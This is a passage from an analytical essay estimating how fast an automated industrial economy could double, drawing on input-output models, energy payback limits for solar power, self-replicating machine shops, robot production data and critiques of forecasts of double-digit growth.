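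Automated industry could also copy its best plants instead of its average ones. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets 40–50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only about a third of this gap to things that AI could supply everywhere, such as good management and technical skill, and the rest to pricing, location and errors in the data. That leaves a gain of about 12% in manufacturing, and he assumes 10% elsewhere.

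Binder then assumes that half of this gain only saves labour, which hardly matters when labour is cheap. The other half reduces every input, so a factory needs about 6% less capital and material for the same output, which has a modest effect on growth. No study has measured how the gap between plants divides between these two kinds of saving, so the even split is a guess.

Binder's figure is far below the factor of two to four that Davidson and Hadshar expected from AI management, but it is better supported because it excludes advantages that other plants could not copy.

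### Cheaper machines that wear out sooner

Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and lasts 20 years, while a flimsier version costs $60,000, does the same work and lasts three. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs its owner about $7,900 a year and the flimsy one $21,500. In an economy growing at 0.7 per year, money spent on a machine could have grown at that rate elsewhere, so the durable machine costs $70,000 a year and the flimsy one $48,000. Most of the durable machine's working life comes too late to matter, because after ten years the economy is about a thousand times larger.

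Binder has no data on how much sooner cheaper equipment would wear out, so he infers this from current practice. If owners have chosen the best design at 5% interest, making a machine 1% cheaper must cost them as much in extra wear as it saves in interest. At a growth rate of 0.7, the same 1% saves 14 times as much while the extra wear stays the same, so owners would do better with the cheaper design.

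This reasoning shows which way to change a design, but not how far. Taken to the extreme, it leads to designs that Binder considers implausible, because foundations still have to hold up a building and cables still have to carry a current. He therefore needed a limit for each kind of equipment, and used guesses by Anthropic's AI model Claude. For each kind, Claude listed the main components, assessed which ones had room for redesign and picked a single number, with no measurements to support it.

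The limits alone would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85. About half of the gain would come from nonresidential buildings. Binder considers the total more reliable than any single estimate, since most equipment has a core that nobody could make much cheaper. Errors in individual estimates may also cancel out, unless Claude was too optimistic about all of them. A more cautious version reduces all capital by 10%, which Binder thinks is probably too little.

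### More machine labour and older methods

Binder estimates that robots and computing would replace a worker at about 8% of the worker's present wage. A factory could then use simple presses loaded by robots instead of an expensive automatic line. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how strongly the ratio of labour to capital responds to their relative price. If it is zero, the ratio stays fixed however cheap labour becomes. If it is 0.5, a twelvefold fall in the price of labour leads factories to use about three and a half times as much labour per unit of capital.

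In Binder's calculation, half of all industries cut the machinery they need per unit of output by more than 50%, and half more than double their use of robots and computing. He warns against taking the exact results too seriously. Economists estimated the elasticities from small changes in wages, and a 92% fall in wages is far outside that range.

Old factories provide more direct evidence because they actually ran. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with more and better machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. If labour had been free throughout, the maximum growth rate would have more than halved from 1947 to 2017. In Binder's example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers can be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five, because it needs much less machinery.

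To combine methods from different periods, Binder treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as separate islands. They can trade goods from only 97 of the 398 sectors, those whose goods have changed little enough to compare. A program finds the cheapest source of each good. Each island has to make its goods entirely with its own year's methods, so a 1972 aluminum smelter requires 1972 construction and 1972 law firms. All the robots and computers come from the 2017 island. The program takes most heavy materials from the oldest islands and most machinery from the 1987 island.

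The comparison is most reliable for goods that Binder can measure in tonnes or units of energy. Using old recipes only for these goods, and removing what people need, gives a growth rate of 1.12 per year. For many other goods, including most machinery, he has to compare inflation-adjusted sales, which may not capture changes in quality.

Timber is a less obvious weakness. Binder assumes that wood takes about 90 days to get from forest to mill, because there are already trees to cut. But an economy that doubled several times could run out of forests, and new trees take far longer than a year to grow. Even a one-year delay would lower the growth rates with old recipes by 0.15 to 0.45. Other materials could replace much of the wood, but the old recipes do not include that change.

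Binder also assumes that old factories had the same spare capacity as those in 2017. If factories in 1947 already ran longer hours than those in 2017, the estimated gain from running them round the clock is too large.

### What the changes add up to

All the rates in this table assume round-the-clock running, include the cost of robots and computing, and use lags shortened by automation.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
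|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and services for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, cheaper equipment and more machine labour | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| The same, with equipment as cheap as Claude's limits allow | 1.41 | 6 months |
| Old recipes for the most comparable goods, without offices and services for people | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
| Old recipes for all 97 goods, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

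The last row does not include the separate estimate for more machine labour, because the old recipes already use more of it. Using Claude's limits instead of Binder's central assumption about equipment shortens the doubling time by less than three weeks.

The price of machine labour matters more. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, machine labour would cost about 80% of a human wage, and there would be much less reason to return to labour-intensive methods.

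Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, which means a doubling time of four to eight months. The slow end has better support, because the most reliable changes give doubling times of seven and a half to nine and a half months, while anything under six months requires several uncertain changes to work together. Binder also did not recalculate the slowdown from poorer ores and dwindling oil for the new methods.

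### A machine shop one-fifth the size

Shrinking the machines could shorten copying time much further. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Carl Feynman (2024) proposes an automated machine shop that fits in a one-metre cube and weighs about 50 kilograms. Inside, a robot 30 centimetres tall would operate a small mill, a lathe, an oven and other tools. The shop would copy itself in five weeks.

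Feynman, an engineer, first estimates how long a machinist would take to build a full-size machine shop. He takes the price of the shop's machines, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages, which gives about a year of work. A professional machinist he asked agreed with this estimate. A robot running nonstop would need a quarter of that time, but Feynman doubles that to six months because the robot would be clumsier. Tools one-fifth as large would work five times as fast, which reduces the time to five weeks.

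The last step relies on geometry. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed in metres per second, a cut one-fifth as long takes a fifth of the time. The small machine removes much less metal per hour, but it weighs only 1/125 as much as the large one, so it produces five times as much per kilogram of machinery. Davidson and Hadshar make the same general point, noting that bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms and that small objects have more surface for their volume through which to absorb material.

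Not everything improves with smaller size. Electric motors have to be larger in proportion to the rest of the machine. Small parts heat and cool quickly, which helps when hardening steel but makes a small furnace hard to keep hot. Small batches of molten steel also cool quickly, so a steel mill has a minimum size. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible mill would melt a cubic metre at a time and could supply 15,000 of his shops. Chemical reactions are no faster in a smaller factory, and a chip factory already works at microscopic scale.

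The first step of the estimate is also doubtful. The price of a lathe reflects the labour used in a modern supply chain, where specialised machines do most of the work. One reader pointed out that factories use such machines to make the thin steel plates in motor cores, and that milling each plate separately would take far too long. A robot with a few general-purpose tools might therefore need much more than a machinist's year of work. Feynman acknowledges that he may have overlooked some important machines, though he included special tools for winding motors and grinding ball bearings.

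Imported parts are a more basic limit. By weight, the shop's supplies are 92% steel and 6% lubricant and cutting fluid. The remaining 2%, about a kilogram per copy, includes the electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. But a kilogram of electronics takes far more industry to make than a kilogram of steel. Feynman's plan calls for a billion shops within three years, and so a billion sets of these parts. Unless production of the parts could also double every five weeks, the shops would soon have to wait for them. The electricity supply would have to grow as quickly, since each shop draws three kilowatts continuously.

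The five-week estimate therefore covers only one part of industry, which gets its materials, power and electronics from the rest. It has the same fault as Hanson's figure for factories, which applied the speed of a machine shop to the whole economy.

Small shops also make small products, but a ship has to be large enough for its cargo, and a press that shapes car doors has to be larger than a door. In Feynman's scheme, the shops would multiply at the smallest size and then build larger versions of themselves, which would build still larger ones. By his figures, one miniature shop could become 50,000 tonnes of machinery in two years, while a full-size one would become only 100 tonnes. If the copying time is right, starting small would be well worth the delay in building up to full size.

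The shops would not need to last long. Feynman expects each to make at least seven copies before it wears out, which would take about eight months. If every shop failed after its seventh copy, the number of shops would still grow by a factor of 1.99 every five weeks, compared with 2 if they never wore out. This supports Binder's case for short-lived equipment, which gets stronger as copying gets faster.

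NASA's 1980 study of a self-replicating factory on the Moon dealt with a harder version of the problem, because freight to the Moon is so expensive that the factory would have to make nearly all of its own parts from local materials. It would need to make solar cells from the start, because there is no wind, and it would be short of carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen. *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* calls the plan overly ambitious. In the same year, William Bradley, a consultant at NASA headquarters, developed the idea of a self-replicating machine shop that people would control remotely (described in Freitas and Merkle 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). Bradley's idea is much closer to Feynman's proposal, but the lunar factory is the better model for an industrial base because it includes the mines, furnaces and power supply that a machine shop would need from outside.

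### Would growth speed up with experience?

Products usually get cheaper as industry makes more of them. An *experience curve* relates a product's cost to the total number ever made. Davidson and Hadshar use such curves to estimate how quickly growth would accelerate, reasoning that if robots became twice as easy to make, their number would grow twice as fast.

Davidson and Hadshar collect studies in which production has to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve costs in hardware industries, 2 to 10 times in energy and 1 to 10 times in chemicals. An investment firm estimates one doubling for robots but does not publish its data. The figure for the whole economy is three. From this evidence, Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

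Suppose that the doubling time halves after every three doublings and that the first three take a year each. The next three then take 18 months in total, and the three after that take nine months. After a little over five years, industry would be 512 times its original size.

The figures for the whole economy and for agriculture come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and they measure how much research it takes to raise productivity, not the effect of experience. An industry that only made more copies of its existing plants would not be doing that research.

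Industry has made far more machine tools than it now owns, since many have worn out, so the stock in use could double well before the total ever made does. For a new product such as humanoid robots, the stock is closer to the total ever made.

The larger problem is that experience curves measure cost, but growth also depends on construction time. Halving the cost of capital doubles *a*, the yearly yield of a unit of working capital, but does not by itself change construction time. This table starts from *a* = 0.8 and compares doubling times with and without a fixed six-month construction lag.

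| Times cost has halved | Doubling time without a lag | With a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 months | 14.0 months |
| 1 | 5.2 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 2.6 months | 5.5 months |
| 3 | 1.3 months | 3.8 months |

Halving costs three times makes growth eight times faster without a construction lag, but less than four times faster with one. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate the curves to doubling times of less than a day. To double that fast with a six-month lag, capital would have to yield about 10<sup>57</sup> times its own value every year, so construction would also have to become enormously faster.

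Experience does not reliably shorten construction. Average build times for US factories did not fall between 2018 and 2025, although builders gained years of practice. Some ways of cutting costs lengthen construction. A larger plant, for example, often lowers the cost per tonne but usually takes longer to build. Building the same design repeatedly should help more, because crews could learn from one site to the next and planners could reuse a schedule that worked.

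A reader of Davidson and Hadshar suggested that more intelligent workers would learn faster, so costs would halve after fewer doublings. That is plausible for lessons that need only better analysis of existing data. But the industries behind the curves mostly took years to double, which gave engineers time to test a new design before building many more plants. If industry doubled every four months, it would be eight times larger by the end of a one-year durability test, and most of its plants would have been built without the results.

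## Find the limit set by energy

Making machines takes energy, however cheap they become. *Energy payback time* is how long an energy system takes to deliver the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, the number of panels grows at a rate of 0.1 per day and doubles in about a week. In general, an energy system's growth rate cannot exceed 1 divided by its payback time.

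This limit does not depend on prices. If panels became half as expensive but took as much energy to make as before, they could not multiply any faster.

The idea of a solar breeder, a solar plant that powers the making of more solar plants, is decades old. Lindmayer (1977), in *Solar breeder*, estimated an energy payback time of 6.4 years for a typical silicon panel, or 3.8 years in favourable conditions. Large installations today have a payback time of about a year. Gusdorf (1992), in *Energy paybacks and renewable breeders*, treated the solar breeder as a way to analyse any energy source.

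An energy industry's growth rate multiplied by its payback time gives the share of its output that it needs to grow. Carbajales-Dale, Barnhart and Benson (2014), in *Can we afford storage?*, calculated this share for solar power in 2012, when capacity was growing by about 60% a year. It ranged from 20% to 150%, depending on the type of panel. Makers of some panels were therefore using more electricity than all their installed panels produced. Other power stations supplied the difference, which is possible only while solar is small. According to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013), if solar grew to supply 10% of the world's electricity with no improvement in payback time, making new panels would use 9%. In an economy that gets all its energy from solar, the share needed for growth cannot exceed 100%.

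### What present solar panels allow

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder applies this limit to the US input-output tables, assuming full automation, factories running at emergency levels and no capital that serves only workers. With today's energy sources, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 per year. If electricity replaces all fuels and comes from present-day solar farms, power generation becomes by far the slowest sector, with a payback time of 1.6 years. The economy's maximum growth rate then falls to 0.48 per year, a doubling time of 17 months.

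A reader of Davidson and Hadshar argued that solar payback, which he put at one to four years, was a hard limit on how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. Another replied that no law of physics requires payback to take a year, since some plants, such as duckweed, double in a day or two. The first reader agreed that payback could become much shorter, but expected fragility to set the limit, because a panel has to survive windstorms. The one-to-four-year limit holds for present panels, but a shorter payback is physically possible.

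### A panel as light as paper

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy needed to make a material from natural resources. No furnace can separate iron from the oxygen in its ore with less than this minimum. For most materials it is between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that. Better smelters therefore could not cut payback from a year to days.

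Using less material could cut the energy needed to build solar panels more than switching materials could. The energy needed per kilogram varies by a factor of about ten between materials, but the thickness of a layer can vary by a factor of thousands. Most of the mass of today's panels helps them survive decades outdoors. Binder, with Claude's help, designs a solar power system to last one year, because an energy system that doubles every few weeks gains almost nothing from lasting longer.

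The panel is a plastic film that unrolls across the ground, held down by steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre, a little more than office paper. A square metre takes 4.1 MJ to make and delivers 40 watts on average, day and night, at a sunny site. It takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the panel alone.

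Getting the power to factories takes much more. The table shows the payback time for a system that stores energy for the night and sends power 1,000 kilometres.

| Part of the system | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days |
| Total | 10.4 days |

The panels contribute more than 28 hours because extra panels have to make up for losses in the iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge.

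The total is based on today's energy use per kilogram of material. If every process used only the thermodynamic minimum, the energy payback time would be 3.4 days. Binder finds that fossil fuels and nuclear power could also have payback times of days to weeks at their physical limits, but fossil fuels would run out and large reactors take a long time to build.

### From payback time to doubling time

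With a payback time of 10.4 days, the system could grow by at most 1/10.4, or 0.096, per day. It would double in 7.2 days if nothing else took energy or time.

Materials also spend time in furnaces and on production lines, and a panel installed at sunset produces nothing until morning. On average, energy goes into the system 2.4 days before the system starts to return it. Putting this lag into the delay equation lowers the growth rate to 0.079 per day and lengthens the doubling time to 8.7 days.

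The factories that make the system also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ to build, and the metal it produces in a year takes 62 million MJ to make. Building the cell therefore takes as much energy as making the metal it produces in 16 days. The average for all the factories and vehicles involved is about 15 days.

Suppose the system delivers one unit of energy a day and grows at a rate of *g* per day. Making new panels, lines and batteries takes 10.4*g* units a day. The factories that do this work contain about 15 days' worth of that energy, or 154*g* units. They also have to grow at the rate *g*, which takes another 154*g*² units a day. If all the energy goes into growth, then

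154*g*² + 10.4*g* = 1

The solution is *g* = 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. At that rate, 56% of the energy goes directly into the new power system and 44% into new factories.

Finally, the factories take time to build. Claude estimates that most take two to three weeks, and that smelting cells and porcelain kilns take up to five weeks because they have to warm up slowly. With these build times and the supply-chain delay included, the doubling time is 16 days.

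| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct energy only | 35 | 7 days |
| Direct energy and supply-chain delay | 29 | 9 days |
| Direct energy and factories, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Direct energy and factories, with all delays | 16 | 16 days |

Binder's other designs, with and without storage or long-distance transmission, double in 9 to 23 days.

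### Why short delays matter here

A ten-day delay adds 2% to the effective cost of capital at a growth rate of 0.7 per year, and 55% at 16 per year.

The assumption that factories take two to three weeks to build is therefore important. If they took six months, with spending spread evenly and everything else unchanged, the doubling time would be about 33 days. If they took a year, it would be about 51 days, and the energy system would grow at less than a third of the rate Binder calculates.

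Transport has a similar effect. Most materials move two or three times between the mine and the finished system, so a ten-day delay at each move adds 20 to 30 days. Binder finds that even if each move takes 12 days, all four designs could double within about a month.

Delays matter even more with better technology. If every process used the thermodynamic minimum of energy, and no storage or long-distance transmission were needed, energy payback would take 11 hours. An average delay of 1.4 days would then cut the growth rate by two-thirds, before counting any factories.

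### How much depends on the design

Nobody makes panels like these on a commercial scale. The best cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder assumes 25% for whole panels, the top of his 22–25% range. But the panels account for less than a fifth of the payback time, so tripling the energy needed to make them would raise it from 10.4 days to only 14.

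Durability matters even less for growth. In a system that doubles every 16 days, equipment more than three months old makes up only about 2% of the total. Panels that failed after three months instead of a year would therefore barely slow growth, though having to replace them so often would be a nuisance once growth stopped. The panels would still have to survive storms, and only the staples would hold such a light film down.

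The batteries are a bigger risk. Binder's batteries take 3.8 units of energy to make for each unit they can deliver per charge, while those in Carbajales-Dale and colleagues' data take 153 on average. Binder's batteries also rely on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. If the batteries didn't work, the system could do without storage and double in 23 days, but its factories would have to stop every night. The reader who proposed the hard limit pointed out that aluminium smelters and chip factories cannot easily do that.

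Claude also estimated how much equipment the factories need, and most of its designs are lighter than today's plants. Binder checks this by using the capital needs of present-day industry instead, which raises the doubling time without delays from 13 days to 32. If all the extra energy went into factories that took a year to build, the doubling time would be roughly 80 days. That is probably the better figure for anyone who accepts the new solar system but doubts that factories could become much lighter or faster to build.

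By Binder's figures, making the perovskite would use up known reserves of both cesium and iodine before the system reached 70 terawatts. That is less than two doublings from 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present energy use. Industry could extract iodine from seawater, and Binder expects that a design without cesium is possible. Even with enough materials, panels that started at 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days would cover all the land on Earth in about four and a half months.

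### A limit for one sector

Binder's calculation covers the power system and the factories that make it. It leaves out most of what the rest of the economy needs, including robots and computer chips. Including these could only lengthen the doubling time, so 16 days is a minimum for an economy that runs on this design, if the estimates behind it are correct. A better energy source could lower the minimum.

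Other sectors would probably be slower. When Binder makes energy free in the model of today's technology, the growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, which still means a doubling time of five and a half months. Steelworks and machine tool makers then become the main constraint.

Chip factories show how far the rest of industry would have to change. The chip plant in the earlier example had an average lag of 18 months. At a growth rate of 16 per year, that lag would make its capital about 26 billion times as expensive as with no lag. An economy that needed new plants like this could not come close to doubling every 16 days.

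Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with energy, but thinks vehicles, robots and chips might not. Their supply chains are longer, and it is harder to estimate from physics how fast their production could grow. *Part 4* therefore supports only the claim that energy supply by itself would not prevent the economy from doubling in weeks.

### What flies and rats prove

Living things already copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use animals with brains to estimate how fast advanced machines could multiply, reasoning that bacteria may be too simple to build a modern economy. They give doubling times of days for fruit flies and about six weeks for rats.

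Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a fruit-fly population can double in about a day. A fly takes seven days to mature in warm conditions, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so if every egg survives, two flies become 202 in eight days. The population can double in less time than a fly takes to mature, just as an industry with a short payback time can double in less time than it takes to build a plant.

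Measured populations grow more slowly. *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table* reports doubling times of 3.7 to 5.9 days for house flies from five dairies in Saudi Arabia. House flies are a different and larger species, but these figures account for deaths among eggs and young, so they support a doubling time of several days better than one of a single day.

Larger animals multiply more slowly still. According to the theory in *Biological scaling in green algae*, a population's growth rate is inversely proportional to the fourth root of body mass. A 100-kilogram animal weighs about 100 million times as much as a fruit fly, so its population should grow about 100 times more slowly. If flies double in a day, the larger animals would take about 100 days. The theory is based on how bodies take in and distribute energy, so it may not apply to machines, but it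 is a reason not to assume that large robots could multiply as fast as flies.

Davidson and Hadshar first presented the biological figures as an upper bound on speed. In later discussion, Davidson agreed that this was wrong and that the estimate could err in either direction. Engineers might do better than evolution, but an industrial base might require abilities that flies lack, such as making steel or following instructions to build a machine.

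They also depend on other organisms for energy. Flies and rats eat food that plants have already made, so their doubling times don't include the time needed to expand the food supply. One reader proposed growing a gram of engineered flies into enough tissue for ten billion 100-kilogram "biorobots". At two days per doubling, that would take 100 days. But the last doubling would add 500 million tonnes of flies in two days, which would require at least that weight of food.

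Duckweed and algae are a better comparison because they collect their own sunlight. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, so a solar-powered system can copy itself far faster than today's panels could. But algae don't generate electricity, build large rigid structures or send power over long distances. Binder expects even advanced nanotechnology to take weeks to double if it had to store energy overnight and move it across a country. He does not rule out several days if it could do everything where the sunlight fell.

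## Turn the maximum rate into a forecast

The maximum balanced growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of plants and reinvests everything it makes. A forecast has to start from the plants that exist and allow for what people consume. It also needs a date for full automation, and most of the disagreement is about that date.

### Starting from today's capital

Binder models the change using US input-output tables condensed to 71 sectors. From the day of full automation, an imaginary planner decides how much each sector produces and where new capital goes, while people keep consuming what they consume now. Machinery and primary metals double within months, because the United States makes so little of either that a small shift of resources is enough. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and take a lot of capital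 to expand. Electricity doubles in about four years, then again in about two more.

The basic version of the model has no construction lags, so new capital can be used as soon as it is made. Electricity then takes 4.3 years to double if plants keep their present hours, and 2.4 years if they run round the clock. A six-month lag on all capital raises the round-the-clock figure to 4.1 years. The four-year estimate therefore fits either present hours without lags or continuous running with fairly short lags. With both present hours and lags, the first doubling would take longer.

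This table gives the time for electricity output to double when plants run round the clock.

| Most of output that can be reinvested | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag | Second doubling, with six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 1.9 years more |
| Half | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 2.3 years more |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 3.2 years more |

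A six-month lag delays the first doubling by more than a year and a half. Nothing is under construction at the start, and the economy needs new machine shops before it can equip many new power stations, so the lag recurs at each step.

Large American factories imply a lag of about 14 months for structures, and equipment might take one month. If the two have equal weight, the average lag is between seven and eight months. The first doubling would then take a little under five years if half of output is reinvested. It could come sooner if industry had shifted towards automation and capital goods before the last human tasks disappeared, or later if investors were slow to redirect their money.

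Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most, even if nothing were lost in the conversion. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of them are in use, and much of the rest is housing.

Starting small delays growth only modestly. In a simpler calculation, investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into a separate automated industry that reinvests all its own output. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13%, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. The smaller share is 1/130 of the larger, which leaves the new industry about seven doublings behind, so at one doubling a year it reaches a given size about seven years later.

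### How many robots industry makes now

If plants run round the clock, the transition model has more than 20 million robots in its fourth year and hundreds of millions by its eighth. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that actual production is far smaller.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
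| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month figure for humanoids is the least useful. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because humanoids can't yet do much useful work. Production of robotic arms, which do useful work in large numbers, has grown slowly.

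These trends don't show what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, so Denain and Rivière look at wartime production. American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8 a year after it. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value. With a similar jump, established kinds of robots would double every 10 to 16 months. Synthetic rubber is a less encouraging case, because the United States took four years to build that industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and huge government spending.

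If demand for humanoids jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used these reducers. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build at best in China, and two years or more in most Western countries.

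Only the faster of these estimates are compatible with the transition model. If production doubled every year, reaching a stock of 20 million robots after four years would require making about 7 million a year by the end of the third year. That is more than twice the rate Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable. However, they assume that people still run the factories, and they leave out robots building robots, the process the transition model describes.

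### How much people consume

With consumption fixed, investment in the basic transition model passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. No real economy would hold consumption down for that long, as Binder acknowledges.

Economists usually treat saving as a choice between consuming now and consuming more later. If *r* is the maximum growth rate, the best growth rate for the people making that choice is

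*g* = (*r* − *ρ*) / *η*

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer. A dollar left in industry grows at the rate *r*. An extra dollar of consumption becomes less valuable at the rate *ρ* + *ηg*, partly because people have to wait and partly because they will be richer. Saving more is worthwhile until the two rates are equal, which gives the formula.

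Most estimates of *η* lie between 1 and 2. With *r* at 0.59, *η* at 1.5 and *ρ* at 0.1, the growth rate is 0.33 per year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an almost identical illustration, in which consumption lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32 per year and raises the doubling time from 14 months to about 26. A discount rate of 0.1 is high by ordinary standards, but it would make sense if people thought there was a serious chance each year that war or another disaster would destroy their savings.

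Binder's essay gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Halving a growth rate of 0.8 gives nearly the same result, so the 20-month figure seems to leave out construction lags and the rising cost of mining. With both included, reinvesting half of what remains after replacing worn-out equipment also gives a growth rate of about 0.32. In Binder's main estimate, consumption lengthens the doubling time much more than construction lags do. The lags add about two months, and consuming half of output adds another twelve.

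An economy that consumes half its output still gets richer, since the goods going to consumers double as often as everything else, but it falls behind one that consumes less. If two countries start out equal, with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 per year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the production of the second after two years. Binder expects competition between countries to keep reinvestment high. Rival states do have a good reason to save more than the formula suggests, though a government could also decide that it was rich enough to defend itself and let people spend.

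### The case against double-digit growth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and others in the industry expect the economy to be doubling every year at some point in the 2030s. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a much more reasonable expectation. They hold this view even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and agree that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labour.

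They start with the size of the economy instead of its growth rate. An economy that is twice as rich in 15 years has grown by 4.7% a year, and one that is ten times as rich has grown by 16.6%. Another 15 years at the faster rate would make it a hundred times as rich. They suspect that most people who think about it this way would choose a lower growth rate. They may be right, but this is evidence about people's intuitions and doesn't identify anything that would stop factories from multiplying.

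The substance of their case is a list of five assumptions, all of which they say must hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation happens quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

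Physical growth can be fast without automated research. Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, and Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

The second assumption matters most for the difference between GDP and physical output. Moll and Imas list several things that could keep spending away from automated goods, including messy jobs that machines can't take over, scarce physical inputs, and "relational" goods. Relational goods, as Imas explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast, are goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. If machines make everything else cheap, people may spend most of their money on the company and attention of other people, who are in fixed supply.

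If output of automated goods doubled every year and all other output stayed flat, GDP would grow by less than 10% only if automated goods made up less than about a tenth to a seventh of spending, depending on how statisticians average the prices. Investment in physical capital alone is already about 13% of US GDP, and a boom would raise that share. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid one another for machinery and builders. So for several years, GDP growth of 4–5% would be good evidence that industry was not doubling annually. Later, falling prices could shrink the automated sectors' share of spending so much that GDP would grow slowly even if physical output was growing very fast.

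According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones has also argued that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two. His work with Tonetti emphasizes the tasks that machines do badly. Like Moll and Imas, he expects AI itself to keep improving very rapidly.

Moll has bet on slower growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the other side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, measured up to a year earlier. Using the peak as the baseline excludes rebounds from recessions. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from William MacAskill, who earlier put the doubling time of automated output at a few years or even months. Including three other bettors, the stakes total $240,000 against $60,000.

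At these odds, Moll's side gains on average if the chance of such growth is below 20%, so he can take the bet while believing something much weaker than "extremely unlikely". The result also depends on timing. If full automation came in 2035, Moll would win even if industry doubled every year from then on.

### Is the Industrial Revolution a precedent?

British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, about fifteen times as fast. People who expect explosive growth often cite such accelerations as precedent. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, accepts these figures but thinks the comparison is misleading.

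Clancy finds that years with growth of 0.7%, ten times an average of 0.07%, were relatively common at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Ten times today's average would be around 20%, and growth that high is much rarer. Clancy therefore measures the old acceleration against how much growth varied from year to year. By that measure, an acceleration of the same size today would raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8% a year.

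This is a good reply to anyone who uses history to justify multiplying today's growth rate by ten or fifteen, and it adds to the doubts about Hanson's forecast, which is based on past jumps in growth. It is weaker evidence about what automated factories could do, because year-to-year variation reflects things like harvests and recessions, and a steady economy can still change quickly if whatever limits its growth is removed.

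*Explosive growth from substitution* instead argues that the Industrial Revolution plausibly took off because new technology let people substitute other things for land, which had traditionally constrained production. Labour would be the equivalent constraint now. On this reading, the precedent supports the mechanism behind fast growth but provides little evidence about its timing, since current data don't show clearly how close AI is to replacing labour throughout production. The most uncertain figure is how much human labour AI's own supply chain still uses, which nobody has studied seriously.

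### Remaining human work, delay and regulation

Binder responds to several reasons for expecting slower growth. One is that machines might never learn a few necessary tasks. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. That is more than four doublings, by which time somebody would probably have automated the last tasks.

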